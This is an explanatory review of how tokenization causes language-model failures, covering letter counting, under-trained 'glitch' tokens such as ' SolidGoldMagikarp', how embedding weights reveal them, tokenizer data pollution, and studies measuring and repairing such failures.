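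The evidence so far supports a weaker version of the popular argument, in which tokenization is one cause of letter failures among others. Tokens make letters harder to learn and use, which lowers accuracy, particularly on unfamiliar strings and questions about position. Counting is a separate difficulty that remains even when a model has the letters. The share of letter errors due to tokenization therefore varies with the task and the model.

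### How newer models do

By late 2024, having the model reason in writing before answering had nearly solved letter counting for short English words. Xu and Ma got GPT-4o close to 100% accuracy this way. Without instructions to reason first, GPT-4o got only about 82 to 89% of single letter counts right. Having the model write code to count the letters works for words of any length, as long as it copies the word correctly.

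In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues wrote that many models had improved on the standard strawberry question, but that recent ones still failed on small variants. They support this with individual examples, which show that errors still happened but not how often. Success on the standard question is weak evidence of a general skill, because by then the question was famous enough for its answer to appear in training data. Fu and colleagues had even used "strawberry", with its three Rs, as the worked example in their prompt.

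None of these studies tested the frontier models of late 2026, so their scores don't measure current error rates. A current test would need unfamiliar words and made-up strings, questions about position as well as counts, and separate scores for direct answers, written reasoning and code. A model that reasons before it replies may spell the word out without showing the user, and its correct answer would then be weak evidence that it could answer without that step.

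## Under-trained tokens: how they arise and how the weights reveal them

The second family of failures, unlike letter failures, starts with tokens that the model barely trained on, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J. Researchers noticed these tokens in the embedding matrix before they knew that models fail on them.

### A by-product of clustering

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*) came across the tokens while building a tool that searches for prompts with a chosen effect. The search moves through the embedding space, so they wanted to know how tokens are distributed there. They grouped GPT's 50,257 tokens using k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps.

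Many of the groups consisted of related words. When Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to each group's centre, they kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". They had expected a typical member of each group, but these tokens rarely belonged to the group at all.

For example, suppose a typical token is at distance 1 from the centroid, the average of all the embeddings, and the centre of its group is at distance 0.5 from the centroid. If the line from the centroid to the group's centre is at right angles to the line from that centre to the token, the token is √(1² − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 from the group's centre. A token at the centroid is only 0.5 from that centre, so it is closer than the group's typical members are. It can still belong to a different group whose centre is even closer.

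Rumbelow and Watkins correctly guessed that the odd tokens were close to the centroid in the models they had looked at, after first wrongly suspecting that these tokens had the shortest vectors. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the fifth-closest token to the centroid.

But the pattern did not hold for every model. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) compared three models with the same vocabulary. They also showed each model three examples of copying a string, then asked it to copy 85 of the odd tokens.

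| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the odd tokens tend to be | nearest the centroid | farthest from it | nearest the centroid |
| Distance of the most extreme ones | 1.53–1.54 | 3.32–3.34 | 0.062–0.064 |
| Average distance of all tokens | 3.39 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| Odd tokens copied correctly | 18 of 85 | 43 of 85 | 17 of 85 |

Even in GPT-2 small, a few odd tokens, such as "inventoryQuantity" and "soDeliveryDate", are among the farthest from the centroid, so distance from the centroid isn't a general test for such tokens. But in all three models, the most extreme ones are at nearly the same distance, as we would expect if they were all in about the same place.

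### Where the strings came from

Many of the strings look like stray text from websites and software. " RandomRedditorWithNo" comes from a Reddit username, and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" looks like a field in an online shop's database. "SpaceEngineers" is the name of a computer game. " attRot", the token closest to GPT-J's centroid, is a variable in another game, Kerbal Space Program, according to a comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp II*.

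Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vocabulary came from scraped web text, and that OpenAI then trained its models on more carefully selected text that may not have included such sources. The models would then have had very little training on these tokens.

The merge order gives more clues. BPE numbers its tokens in the order it creates them, and *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024) points out that many odd fragments come just before the longer token that contains them. For example, " TheNitrome" is number 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090. "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are 40240, 40241 and 40242.

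BPE can leave a token almost unused when one string nearly always follows another. Suppose " TheNitrome" occurs 1,000 times in the tokenizer's training data and "Fan" follows it 990 times. Once BPE has created the token " TheNitrome", the pair " TheNitrome" + "Fan" has a count of 990, so BPE will probably merge it soon. After that merge, " TheNitrome" stays in the vocabulary but appears as a separate token in only ten places.

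"GoldMagikarp" doesn't fit this pattern, because " SolidGoldMagikarp" comes 1,251 merges later. A simple explanation is that the name often appeared without a space in front, as in "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", which contains "GoldMagikarp" but not " Solid" with its leading space. The post instead suggests that the tokenizer processed more of this user's messages at a later stage, but BPE has no later stage, because it counts pairs over the whole corpus before every merge.

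### Rare or absent

*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* also disputes the idea that the developers had excluded most of these strings from training. Its main example is " practition", which is on Rumbelow and Watkins's list. The vocabulary also contains the common words " practitioner" and " practitioners". The post reports only 13 occurrences of the shorter token in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, mostly in misspellings such as "practitioneer" and in words broken across lines. The tokenizer almost always uses the longer tokens instead, so " practition" would be rare even if no texts about practitioners had been removed.

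Some of the tokens may even have been common. The string "ÃÂ" repeated many times is a typical result of decoding text with the wrong character set. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* counts 9,468 occurrences of a 64-character version in OpenWebText, all from archive.org. Shorter versions are on Rumbelow and Watkins's list. A model could be trained on such a token thousands of times and learn little except that more of the same text follows it.

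The wider counts suggest that rarity explains glitch tokens better than complete absence does. *Glitch Token Catalog* recorded how many of OpenWebText's 20,610 files contain each GPT-2 token. Most of the known glitch tokens had low counts, and most of the rare tokens it tested caused failures. The string "@#&", for example, appeared in 25 files.

GPT-3's answers support the same conclusion. One commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp II* asked a GPT-3 model for words associated with each token. For " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, it listed "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin", so its training data must have included the name in the context of Bitcoin. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" it listed "Disperse", "Allocate" and "Circulate", which are unrelated to the username.

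The claim that these tokens were missing from training is therefore too strong for the list as a whole. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested only "very little involvement in training". OpenWebText also only approximates GPT-2's data, and it is a weaker guide to GPT-3, the model in which they saw most of the strange behaviour. Settling the question for a particular model requires either its real token counts or a way to estimate them from its weights.

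### What training does to an unused token

If a model has separate input and output matrices, the input row *e* of a token that never occurs in training gets no gradient, so only weight decay changes it. With AdamW, a common training algorithm, each step multiplies the row by a number slightly below 1:

*e* ← (1 − ηλ) *e*

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. After *T* steps, the row has kept this share of its original length:

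(1 − ηλ)^*T* ≈ exp(−ηλ*T*)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, ηλ is 0.00003. After 100,000 steps the exponent is −3, so about 5% of the row's length remains. After 200,000 steps, about 0.25% remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the shrinkage. If the rate falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, about 22% remains. In every case the row shrinks but keeps its random initial direction.

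The output row *u*ᵥ changes at every step. If the model's final vector at some position is *x*, and it gives token *v* the probability *P*(*v*), plain gradient descent changes the row by

−η (*P*(*v*) − *y*) *x*

where *y* is 1 if *v* is the correct next token and 0 if it isn't. For an unused token *y* is always 0, so every position in the training text pushes the row away from *x*. If the model gives the token about the same tiny probability everywhere, the pushes add up to one away from the average final vector.

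Each push is small. Near the start of training, when all 50,257 tokens have roughly equal probabilities, it is about 0.00002 times η*x*. When the token is the correct answer, the pull in the other direction is about 0.99998 times η*x*, so one occurrence outweighs some 50,000 pushes. This helps explain why a token that occurs a few thousand times can be in much better condition than one that never occurs. For the unused token, the pushes get weaker as its probability falls, but nothing ever reverses them. (AdamW rescales these steps, so the actual sizes differ.)

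All unused tokens get nearly the same updates during training, so their output rows come to point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo suggest that the model can use this shared direction to give very low scores to every token that is never the right answer.

In a tied model, one row *w* does both jobs. Weight decay pulls it towards zero while the pushes move it away from the average final vector. Under plain gradient descent, the two balance when

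*w* = −(1/λ) · average of *P*(*v*) *x*

This expression depends on the token only through its probability. Unused tokens in a tied model should therefore move towards the same nonzero vector.

This helps explain the odd tokens' distances in the three models. GPT-2 uses tied embeddings, so its unused tokens should be close together without having especially short vectors. Whether they are near the centroid depends on where training has put the other tokens. The calculation doesn't explain why GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL differ, since both are tied. Rumbelow and Watkins thought that different random starting values might be responsible, but they had no training checkpoints to test this.

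GPT-J has separate input and output matrices, so the input rows of unused tokens should shrink towards zero. They would then all be about as far from the centroid as zero is, which would explain the nearly identical distances in the table. UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, never uses 13 of the 256 possible byte values, so the tokens for those bytes (numbers 124, 125 and 177 to 187 in GPT-2's tokenizer) were almost certainly never used in training. These tokens serve as a control group, and all 13 are among the 27 tokens closest to GPT-J's centroid. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is in the same place, which suggests that GPT-J's training text contained it very rarely, if at all.

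### Finding the tokens without the training data

Land and Bartolo turned these effects into a search method. For models with separate matrices, they rank tokens by the length of the input row, with the shortest first. Tied models need a different measure, so there they start from tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders, the impossible bytes, or extra rows beyond the end of the vocabulary. They average these output rows to get a reference vector *u*₀ and calculate each token's cosine distance from it:

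distance(*v*) = 1 − (*u*ᵥ · *u*₀) / (|*u*ᵥ| |*u*₀|)

A distance near 0 means the token's row points in nearly the same direction as the unused tokens' rows. The measure ignores the row's length, and someone has to supply the reference tokens by hand.

In some models, such as Gemma, all the rows point in fairly similar directions, which could make the distances less informative. Land and Bartolo tried first subtracting the average row or removing the strongest shared direction, but neither consistently improved the results.

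They then tested the 2% of tokens that ranked as least trained, using three prompts. The first describes a device that repeats its input and gives about twenty examples, the second is a question-and-answer exchange that quotes the token, and the third repeats the token many times. They counted a token as confirmed as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% at each of the first three output positions for all three prompts.

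OLMo v1.7, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, allowed a direct check because its developers supplied counts of how often each token occurs in the training data. All the measures correlated strongly with these counts across ten orders of magnitude, so the weights indicated how frequent common tokens were as well as rare ones.

Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on OLMo's whole vocabulary to see how many failures the 2% limit misses.

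| Tokens tested | Number tested | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least trained 2% | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| All the others | 48,582 | 16 | 0.03% |
| Total | 49,575 | 191 | 0.4% |

Testing 2% of the tokens therefore found 92% of the failures. But most of the tokens that looked under-trained still passed, partly because the threshold is strict. Land and Bartolo say that some tokens that pass can still cause trouble in ordinary use. The prompts can also wrongly fail a token, for example when a model keeps translating it into English.

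The length measure depends on how developers apply weight decay, which gives another test of the calculation above. The unused rows in OLMo v1.7, which applies decay to its embeddings, have lengths close to zero, while those in v1, which did not, do not. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply decay only to the rows used in each training step, so their unused rows also keep some length, but they are still short enough for the ranking to work.

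Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1 to 1% of a model's vocabulary as under-trained. Exceptions include AI21's Jamba, at about 0.01%, and Qwen1.5-32B, at 1.6%. They tested only 2% of each vocabulary, so no model could exceed 2%. In Qwen1.5-32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tested tokens were confirmed, so there are probably more among the untested tokens. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### The same tokenizer with different training data

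The strongest evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's data causes the problem comes from models that share a tokenizer.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

GPT-2 was the first model to use its tokenizer, and it has the fewest failures of the three models that share it. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained only in GPT-J and Phi-2, so a string's presence in the vocabulary can't be enough to make a model fail. GPT-2 may still handle the token badly, since a token also goes unconfirmed if the model gives it a probability just above 1%.

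GPT-NeoX was trained on the Pile, the same large public text collection its tokenizer was fitted to, and has only ten confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it has 178. GPT-J was also trained on the Pile but uses GPT-2's tokenizer, and it has twenty times as many as GPT-NeoX. The models also differ in other ways, including size and weight decay, so the mismatch between tokenizer and training data may not explain the whole gap.

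### Fragments, partial characters and unreachable tokens

A mismatch in the data is only one of several ways in which a token can miss out on training.

| Kind of token | Why training misses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| String from the tokenizer's data | the model's training text hardly contains the string | " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J |
| Merge fragment | a longer token almost always replaces it | " gepublic", part of the Dutch " gepubliceerd", in Llama 2 |
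| Partial character | its bytes rarely or never occur as a separate token | the 13 bytes that UTF-8 doesn't use |
| Unreachable token | the tokenizer never produces it from text | multi-digit numbers in StableLM2 |

Merge fragments can arise even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same data. GPT-NeoX's few failures include "FFIRMED", presumably left over from "AFFIRMED". In their original search, Rumbelow and Watkins found 374 tokens that GPT models had trouble repeating and classed 241 of them as "merely confused". Many are word endings such as "bsite" and "ignty", which ChatGPT expanded to "website" and "sovereignty".

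GPT-J's embeddings show the difference between a fragment and the longer token that replaces it. The table gives each token's distance from the centroid, which is about 0.063 for the 13 impossible bytes.

| Fragment | Distance | Longer token | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "StreamerBot" | 0.063 | "TPPStreamerBot" | 0.108 |
| "InstoreAndOnline" | 0.064 | "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" | 0.143 |
| " externalToEVA" | 0.064 | " externalToEVAOnly" | 0.089 |
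| " TheNitrome" | 0.064 | " TheNitromeFan" | 0.064 |
| "GoldMagikarp" | 0.063 | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.063 |

In the first three pairs, the fragment lies among the impossible bytes, while the longer token has moved away from them. This would make sense if GPT-J's training text occasionally contained the longer strings. In the last two pairs, both tokens lie among the impossible bytes. Merging alone would leave only the fragment unused, so the usernames must also have been very rare in the data. The differences are small, and at least one pair reverses the pattern, with "reportprint" farther from the centroid than the longer "embedreportprint".

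A tokenizer's vocabulary is sometimes enough to find likely fragments. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, but it had released a tokenizer for Claude 2, which Land and Bartolo searched for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" in "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of these candidates caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to do so in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

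Partial characters arise because UTF-8 stores some characters as several bytes. An English letter takes one byte, but a Chinese character usually takes three and an emoji four. A tokenizer that merges bytes can create a token for the first two bytes of a character before it creates one for all three, and the two-byte token may then go unused. Land and Bartolo left partial characters out of their repetition test because they can't be written into a prompt as ordinary text.

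To find unreachable tokens, they turned each token into text and ran the tokenizer on it. If the tokenizer didn't return the original token, no text could produce it. The usual causes are configuration mistakes or conflicting rules. StableLM2's developers, for example, reused a tokenizer that had tokens for multi-digit numbers but configured it to split all numbers into single digits. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens were unreachable, and the weights indicated that all of them were untrained.

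Checking the tokenizer and checking the weights can also give different results. OLMo's tokenizer has over 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, yet the weights and the training counts both showed that many of them had occurred in training. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in a software library, which made the same tokenizer split text differently in later use than it had during training.

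### What the vocabulary and the weights disclose about training data

A token's presence in the vocabulary is evidence about the data used to build the tokenizer, while the state of its embedding is evidence about the data used to train the model. The distinction matters when researchers use odd tokens to infer what data a company trained its models on.

| Observation | Evidence about the tokenizer's data | Evidence about the model's data |
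|---|---|---|
| The string has its own token | it was frequent there | none |
| The token has a low number | it was probably very frequent there | none |
| Its input row has shrunk almost to zero | none | the token was very rare or absent |
| The model gives its correct meaning | none | the string probably occurred in context |

BPE counts occurrences, not documents, so one repetitive file can be enough to create a token. The makers of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, published their tokenizer's data, which let Land and Bartolo trace several strange tokens to their source. "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German, came from a single file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect, and "BjKPZFq" came from a single document full of encoded data.

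The best-known case is the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and later used for GPT-5. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a team of Chinese speakers label the vocabulary's Chinese tokens, using web searches to check doubtful ones. Many of the Chinese tokens came from advertising for gambling or pornography, including a phrase that means "win the lottery every day".

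According to the paper's summary, more than 23% of the long Chinese tokens, those with more than two characters, are pornographic or related to gambling. But in the detailed results the share is about 41%, with 219 pornographic tokens (13.2%) and 459 gambling-related ones (27.7%). The 23% figure does appear for a larger set that includes two-character tokens, but there it covers all unwanted content, including video sites and meaningless phrases. Pornography and gambling make up about 20% of that set.

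The labels are also broad. In DeepSeek's vocabulary, the researchers' automatic classifier labeled the phrases for "sexual disease" and "play games" as polluted. The vocabularies still differ greatly. GPT-4o's has 773 polluted long tokens of all kinds, Qwen's has 48, DeepSeek's has 17 and GPT-4's has none.

Zhang and colleagues go on to estimate how common such strings were from the tokens' numbers. A low number means an early merge and so, usually, a frequent string. They fitted this relationship on public text collections, using the form

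frequency = *a* · (token number)^*b*

with a negative *b*, then tried the method on mC4, a public collection of web text. It put the polluted share of mC4's Chinese text at 3.13%, while a manual check found 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. Adding such pages to the Pile in that proportion and building a new tokenizer gave her name the number 181,497, close to the 185,946 it has in OpenAI's vocabulary.

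This experiment supports the estimate only for data that resembles the mixture it used. It also concerns the tokenizer's data, while the paper treats the result as an estimate of GPT-4o's training data, though it acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can verify it. The paper also says the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite word for "hello". The two tokens have similar numbers, so their estimated frequencies should be nearly equal. Most of the factor of 2.6 seems to come from length, because the formula behind the comparison multiplies frequency by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two.

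The models' behaviour suggests that training covered these strings poorly. GPT-4o could repeat 54.2% of the polluted tokens but 96.0% of normal Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strings appeared in the web text used in the first phase of training, but not in the later phases that turn a model into an assistant. In one news page from mC4, they found the name of a gambling game 67 times, mostly at the top and bottom. A model trained on such pages could learn which spam phrases occur together without learning what any of them means.

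OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss makes it possible to look at the embeddings directly, because it uses the same vocabulary as GPT-5. Its matrix has a distinct group of very short rows, as one would expect for unused tokens. If the initial length, the learning rate and the weight decay were known, the length of these rows would even give an estimate of the number of training steps:

*T* ≈ ln(initial length / final length) / (ηλ)

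Many of the Chinese spam tokens are not in this group. Their rows are among the longest for non-English tokens, at about 200. The longest English rows, for words such as " accordingly" and " code", are at about 245. An unused input row can't grow, because it gets no gradient and gpt-oss keeps its input and output matrices separate, so these long rows suggest that the strings occurred in the training data.

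A translation test from September 2025 partly supports this. It covered about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest rows, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Some of the tokens it translated correctly were phrases from pornographic websites, which is good evidence that its training text contained them. The failures are harder to interpret, but if long rows do mean that a string occurred in training, the models must have seen these strings without learning their meaning, as Zhang and colleagues' explanation predicts.

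The test can't identify the source either. Tokens with more search results on GitHub, the code-hosting site, tended to be translated correctly more often, with a rank correlation of 0.448. The strings may have entered the training data from GitHub, which hosts spam pages and lists of words for content filters to block. But strings with more GitHub results may also be more common across the whole web.

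## What glitch tokens do to a model's output, and how they are repaired

A token's weights can show that it was hardly trained, but not what the model will write when the token appears in a prompt. The results range from a small spelling mistake to an insult.

### What the failures look like

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on their own vocabularies, which together contain 182,517 tokens. They asked each model to repeat every token, to spell it with hyphens between the letters, and to give its length. They found 7,895 tokens that failed at least one of these tasks. When a model failed to repeat a token, it wrote one of the following instead:

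| Answer | Text-Davinci-003 (GPT-3) | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 53.2% | 72.4% | 29.7% |
| The question again, or a stock phrase | 24.4% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| A misspelled version of the string | 12.8% | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Something unrelated | 9.7% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| A refusal | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The models differ partly because they have different kinds of glitch tokens. Strings without letters, such as rows of brackets, make up 48% of GPT-4's glitch tokens but only 5% of Llama 2's.

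Text-Davinci-003 answered "Distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", and GPT-3.5 answered "justice" for " davidjl". Other answers were evasive. GPT-3.5 responded to "BundleOrNil" with only "Of course! Here is the repeated string:". When asked to spell "ContainerGap", GPT-4 replied that the question seemed to contain no string. Text-Davinci-003 called the user an idiot, with an expletive, in response to a string made mostly of question marks.

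The insult came at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token, so random sampling didn't cause it. The same prompt should also give the same answer every time at this setting, but Rumbelow and Watkins found that some of their odd tokens made GPT-3's answers vary. A likely reason is that several answers were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding differences between runs decided which ranked first. *Glitch Tokens*, a glossary entry by Raemon and CronoDAS, lists three posts by Watkins about one token, " petertodd".

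A single space can determine whether the failure occurs. Li and colleagues asked Text-Davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. With a space before the name, the tokenizer split it into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered sensibly. Without the space, the text contained the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry.

Larger and newer models fail in the same ways. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) gives examples from a 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters. The model repeated "Azalera" as "saysay" and "ennettuna" as "abcabcabcabc", and it gave the length of "Kapunoang" as 3.

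### Reports about GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6

In *GlitchPatch*, a preprint from October 2026, Tang, Qi and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, but they give good evidence for only one of the three.

The Abkhaz word for "population", "ауааԥсыра", is one of the roughly 200,000 tokens in GPT-5's vocabulary. When a tester asked GPT-5 to repeat the word in 2025, it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". This is a real glitch token because the model failed to copy it from the prompt.

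Tang and colleagues cite the forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), in which an ordinary phrase rather than a rare token triggers the failure in Claude Opus 5. After "see the below" followed by a dash, the model often writes what looks like another user's message. Hruss first suspected a leak of other people's prompts, but now thinks the model treats the prompt as unfinished text and continues it. One reader reproduced this about 70% of the time, while another failed more than 30 times in the Claude app and then succeeded through the API. Pollak, in *What Claude saw below*, also failed at first, when Claude replied that nothing had arrived.

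A larger set of tests supports the author's explanation. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) reports more than 1,300 calls to the model, which Claude ran and an OpenAI model checked. Three dashes, which stand for a horizontal line in the formatting language Markdown, often made Opus 5 write a whole story or essay, but the HTML code for the same line did not. When the input ended in "layout: post", some answers began with "_id", which turns the last word into "post_id". Opus 5 wrote such documents in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts without any instructions, and in none of 24 when given one line explaining that it was chatting with a user.

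Dashes and headings are very common in web text, so under-training can't explain this behaviour. The added instruction also removed the effect without changing the dashes. The fault seems to be in how the model recognises where a user's message ends.

For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum whose title describes an infinite repetition loop. A model can fall into such a loop without any unusual token, so the title alone isn't evidence of a glitch token.

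### What may happen inside the model

The weights of unused tokens suggest an explanation of how these failures arise, though experiments support only parts of it. At the input, the token's embedding *e* may be close to zero. The first attention layer then adds a much longer vector *a*. If *e* has length 0.05, *a* has length 1 and the two are at right angles, the cosine between their sum and *a* is

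1 / √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999

For an embedding of length 1, it would be 0.71. With the short embedding, the running vector therefore depends almost entirely on the surrounding text rather than on the token. (Many models rescale the vector before each layer uses it, so the first layer may still respond to the token's direction.) Later layers would have to produce whatever fits the prompt, which could be an answer like "Distribute".

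The output may cause trouble too. To repeat the string in one step, the model has to give this token the highest score of all, but training has pushed an unused token's output row away from the average final vector. Suppose this lowers the token's score by 5. Its odds against any other token then fall by a factor of

e⁵ ≈ 148

where e is the mathematical constant, even if the earlier layers have identified the token perfectly. The model could avoid this handicap by writing the string in smaller pieces, but only if it knew how to spell it.

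GPT-5's answer to the Abkhaz word is better explained by a failure at the output than at the input. "People" is close in meaning to "population", so the input vector probably carried some of the word's meaning. GPT-3 likewise gave Bitcoin-related words for " gmaxwell". One explanation may therefore not cover every glitch token.

Using their 2024 method GlitchProber, Zhang, Bai and colleagues found unusual attention patterns and MLP activations inside the model when the input contained a glitch token, according to Fan and colleagues. A classifier trained on the activations could often tell glitch tokens from normal ones.

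Fan and colleagues then compared the two kinds of token layer by layer in Mistral-7B, an open model. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values would have to move to match another. The distance was larger inside the MLPs than in the attention outputs, and it grew towards the end of the network. They conclude that the MLPs amplify the difference.

These measurements show that the activations differ, but not that the difference causes the wrong answer. Many glitch tokens are code fragments or parts of foreign words, which would produce different activations from typical English tokens even if the model handled them well. A fairer comparison would use normal tokens of the same kind and length. Activation values also tend to grow in later layers, which alone can increase the distance unless the calculation corrects for it.

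Another measurable sign is the model's uncertainty about what to write. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, use it to search for glitch tokens. For each token *t*, they calculate the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities in a repetition prompt:

*H*(*t*) = −Σ *P*(*v*) log *P*(*v*), summed over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary

If the model gives one answer a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. If it gives ten answers 10% each, the entropy is about 2.3. To avoid running the model on every token, GlitchMiner estimates the entropy for the 32 nearest neighbours of a starting token *t*₀ from the slope at that point:

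*H*(*t*) ≈ *H*(*t*₀) + ∇*H*(*t*₀) · (*e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₀)

The search tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimated entropy and continues from the one whose actual entropy is highest. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it tested were glitch tokens. This shows that uncertainty and failure often occur together, but the search is likely to miss tokens that a model confidently gets wrong.

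Li and colleagues' search tool, GlitchHunter, relies instead on tokens' positions in the embedding space. It links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters, tests samples from each cluster, and repeats the process on the clusters that contain failures. On average it found about 63% of the glitch tokens. The rest were presumably scattered among normal tokens, so not all glitch tokens have distinctive embeddings.

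### Why the counts differ so much

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 glitch tokens, or 17% of the vocabulary, in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The second count is about 40 times the first, but the two studies used very different tests.

Land and Bartolo applied their 1% threshold only to the tokens that looked least trained. Tang and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary and used the rule that Li and colleagues had introduced. That rule gives a token a score of

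*C* = −(repetition + spelling + length)

where each task counts as 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. A token that passes everything scores −3, and any score of −2 or higher makes it a glitch token. One wrong answer about a word's length is enough.

Splitting Tang and colleagues' counts by task shows how much this matters.

| Tokens that | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B |
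|---|---|---|---|---|
| fail repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | 23,464 | 21,740 |
| pass repetition but fail spelling | 4,846 | 3,439 | 11,688 | 7,820 |
| fail only length | 5,447 | 2,390 | 13,135 | 6,485 |
| **Total** | 22,026 | 15,878 | 48,287 | 36,045 |

Llama 3.1 8B can repeat almost half of its glitch tokens without a mistake. With these, it has trouble with the letters inside the token, the same kind of failure that makes it miscount the Rs in " strawberry". The larger model in each family has less than half as many tokens that fail only on length as the smaller one, while repetition failures fall by only 14% in Llama and 7% in Gemma. If both kinds of failure came from the same defect in the tokens, they should fall together. The difference is easier to explain if the larger models are better at spelling and counting.

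Tang and colleagues argue that the length failures are specific to certain tokens, because at least 80 to 88% of each vocabulary passes the length test. But a general weakness at counting would also affect some tokens more than others. Models make more mistakes on long words, for example, but that doesn't mean long words are under-trained.

Li and colleagues' data give another reason to doubt the broad rule. Averaged over the seven models, their glitch tokens made up between 2.1% and 3.4% of the text in three datasets of instructions and conversations. That is one token in every 30 to 50, so many of them must be common. The list includes "doesn", the part of "doesn't" before the apostrophe, and "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 spelled "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", probably because the prompt asked for hyphens. The paper also counts GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word as a glitch, although its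 definition excludes answers in which a model objects on safety grounds.

The repetition test alone flags 21 times as many tokens as Land and Bartolo confirmed. One reason is that the thresholds differ. A model that gives the right string a probability of 30% and another string 40% passes Land and Bartolo's test but fails an exact-match test. Another reason is that Tang and colleagues classify every entry in the vocabulary, including control tokens and partial characters, which other studies leave out.

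The choice of prompt also affects how many failures a test finds. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 repetition failures in version 0.1 of Mistral-7B and 1,020 in version 0.3, and they attribute the drop to better coverage in the training data. Tang and colleagues found 3,058 in version 0.2. Part of this variation comes from differences between the tests, unless version 0.2 was worse than both 0.1 and 0.3.

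Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by counting a token only if the model fails to repeat it with three different prompts. This rule is better for studying glitch tokens as a separate kind of failure, since repeating a string requires no counting or explicit spelling. The three-task rule is broader and measures how many vocabulary entries a model can't fully handle.

That broader group seems to do little harm on standard tests. Tang and colleagues checked four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming on ten models, and found a glitch token in only 1.9% of the test items. Their repair changed the input in 489 cases but changed the result in only seven, correcting five answers and making two wrong.

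### Cases that don't fit the definitions

Glitch tokens can produce plausible wrong answers as well as nonsense. Tang and colleagues' main example is a question about "fortawesome", a name connected with a library of website icons. When the name is written with a space, as "fort awesome", the model describes the icon library. Without the space, the name is a single token, and the model describes a game about building forts. A user could easily take this for an ordinary factual error, because only the comparison with the spaced version shows that the token contributed to it.

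A pair of tokens can also cause a failure. *Improbable bigrams expose vulnerabilities of incomplete tokens in byte-level tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies tokens that begin or end in the middle of a character. For example, one token might end with the first two bytes of a three-byte character, and the next might begin with the third. Together they form valid text. Each may be common in other combinations, but if the two almost never appeared together in the training data, the model may not recognise the character they form. Testing tokens one at a time would miss this failure, as would searching for short embeddings.

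Tang and colleagues' repair experiments indirectly support the idea that neighbours matter, and that tokens which work separately can fail together. They replaced glitch tokens with sequences of normal tokens and ranked the sequences partly by how often each neighbouring pair failed simple tests. When they left pair failures out of the ranking, the repair rate in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50% to 81.73%.

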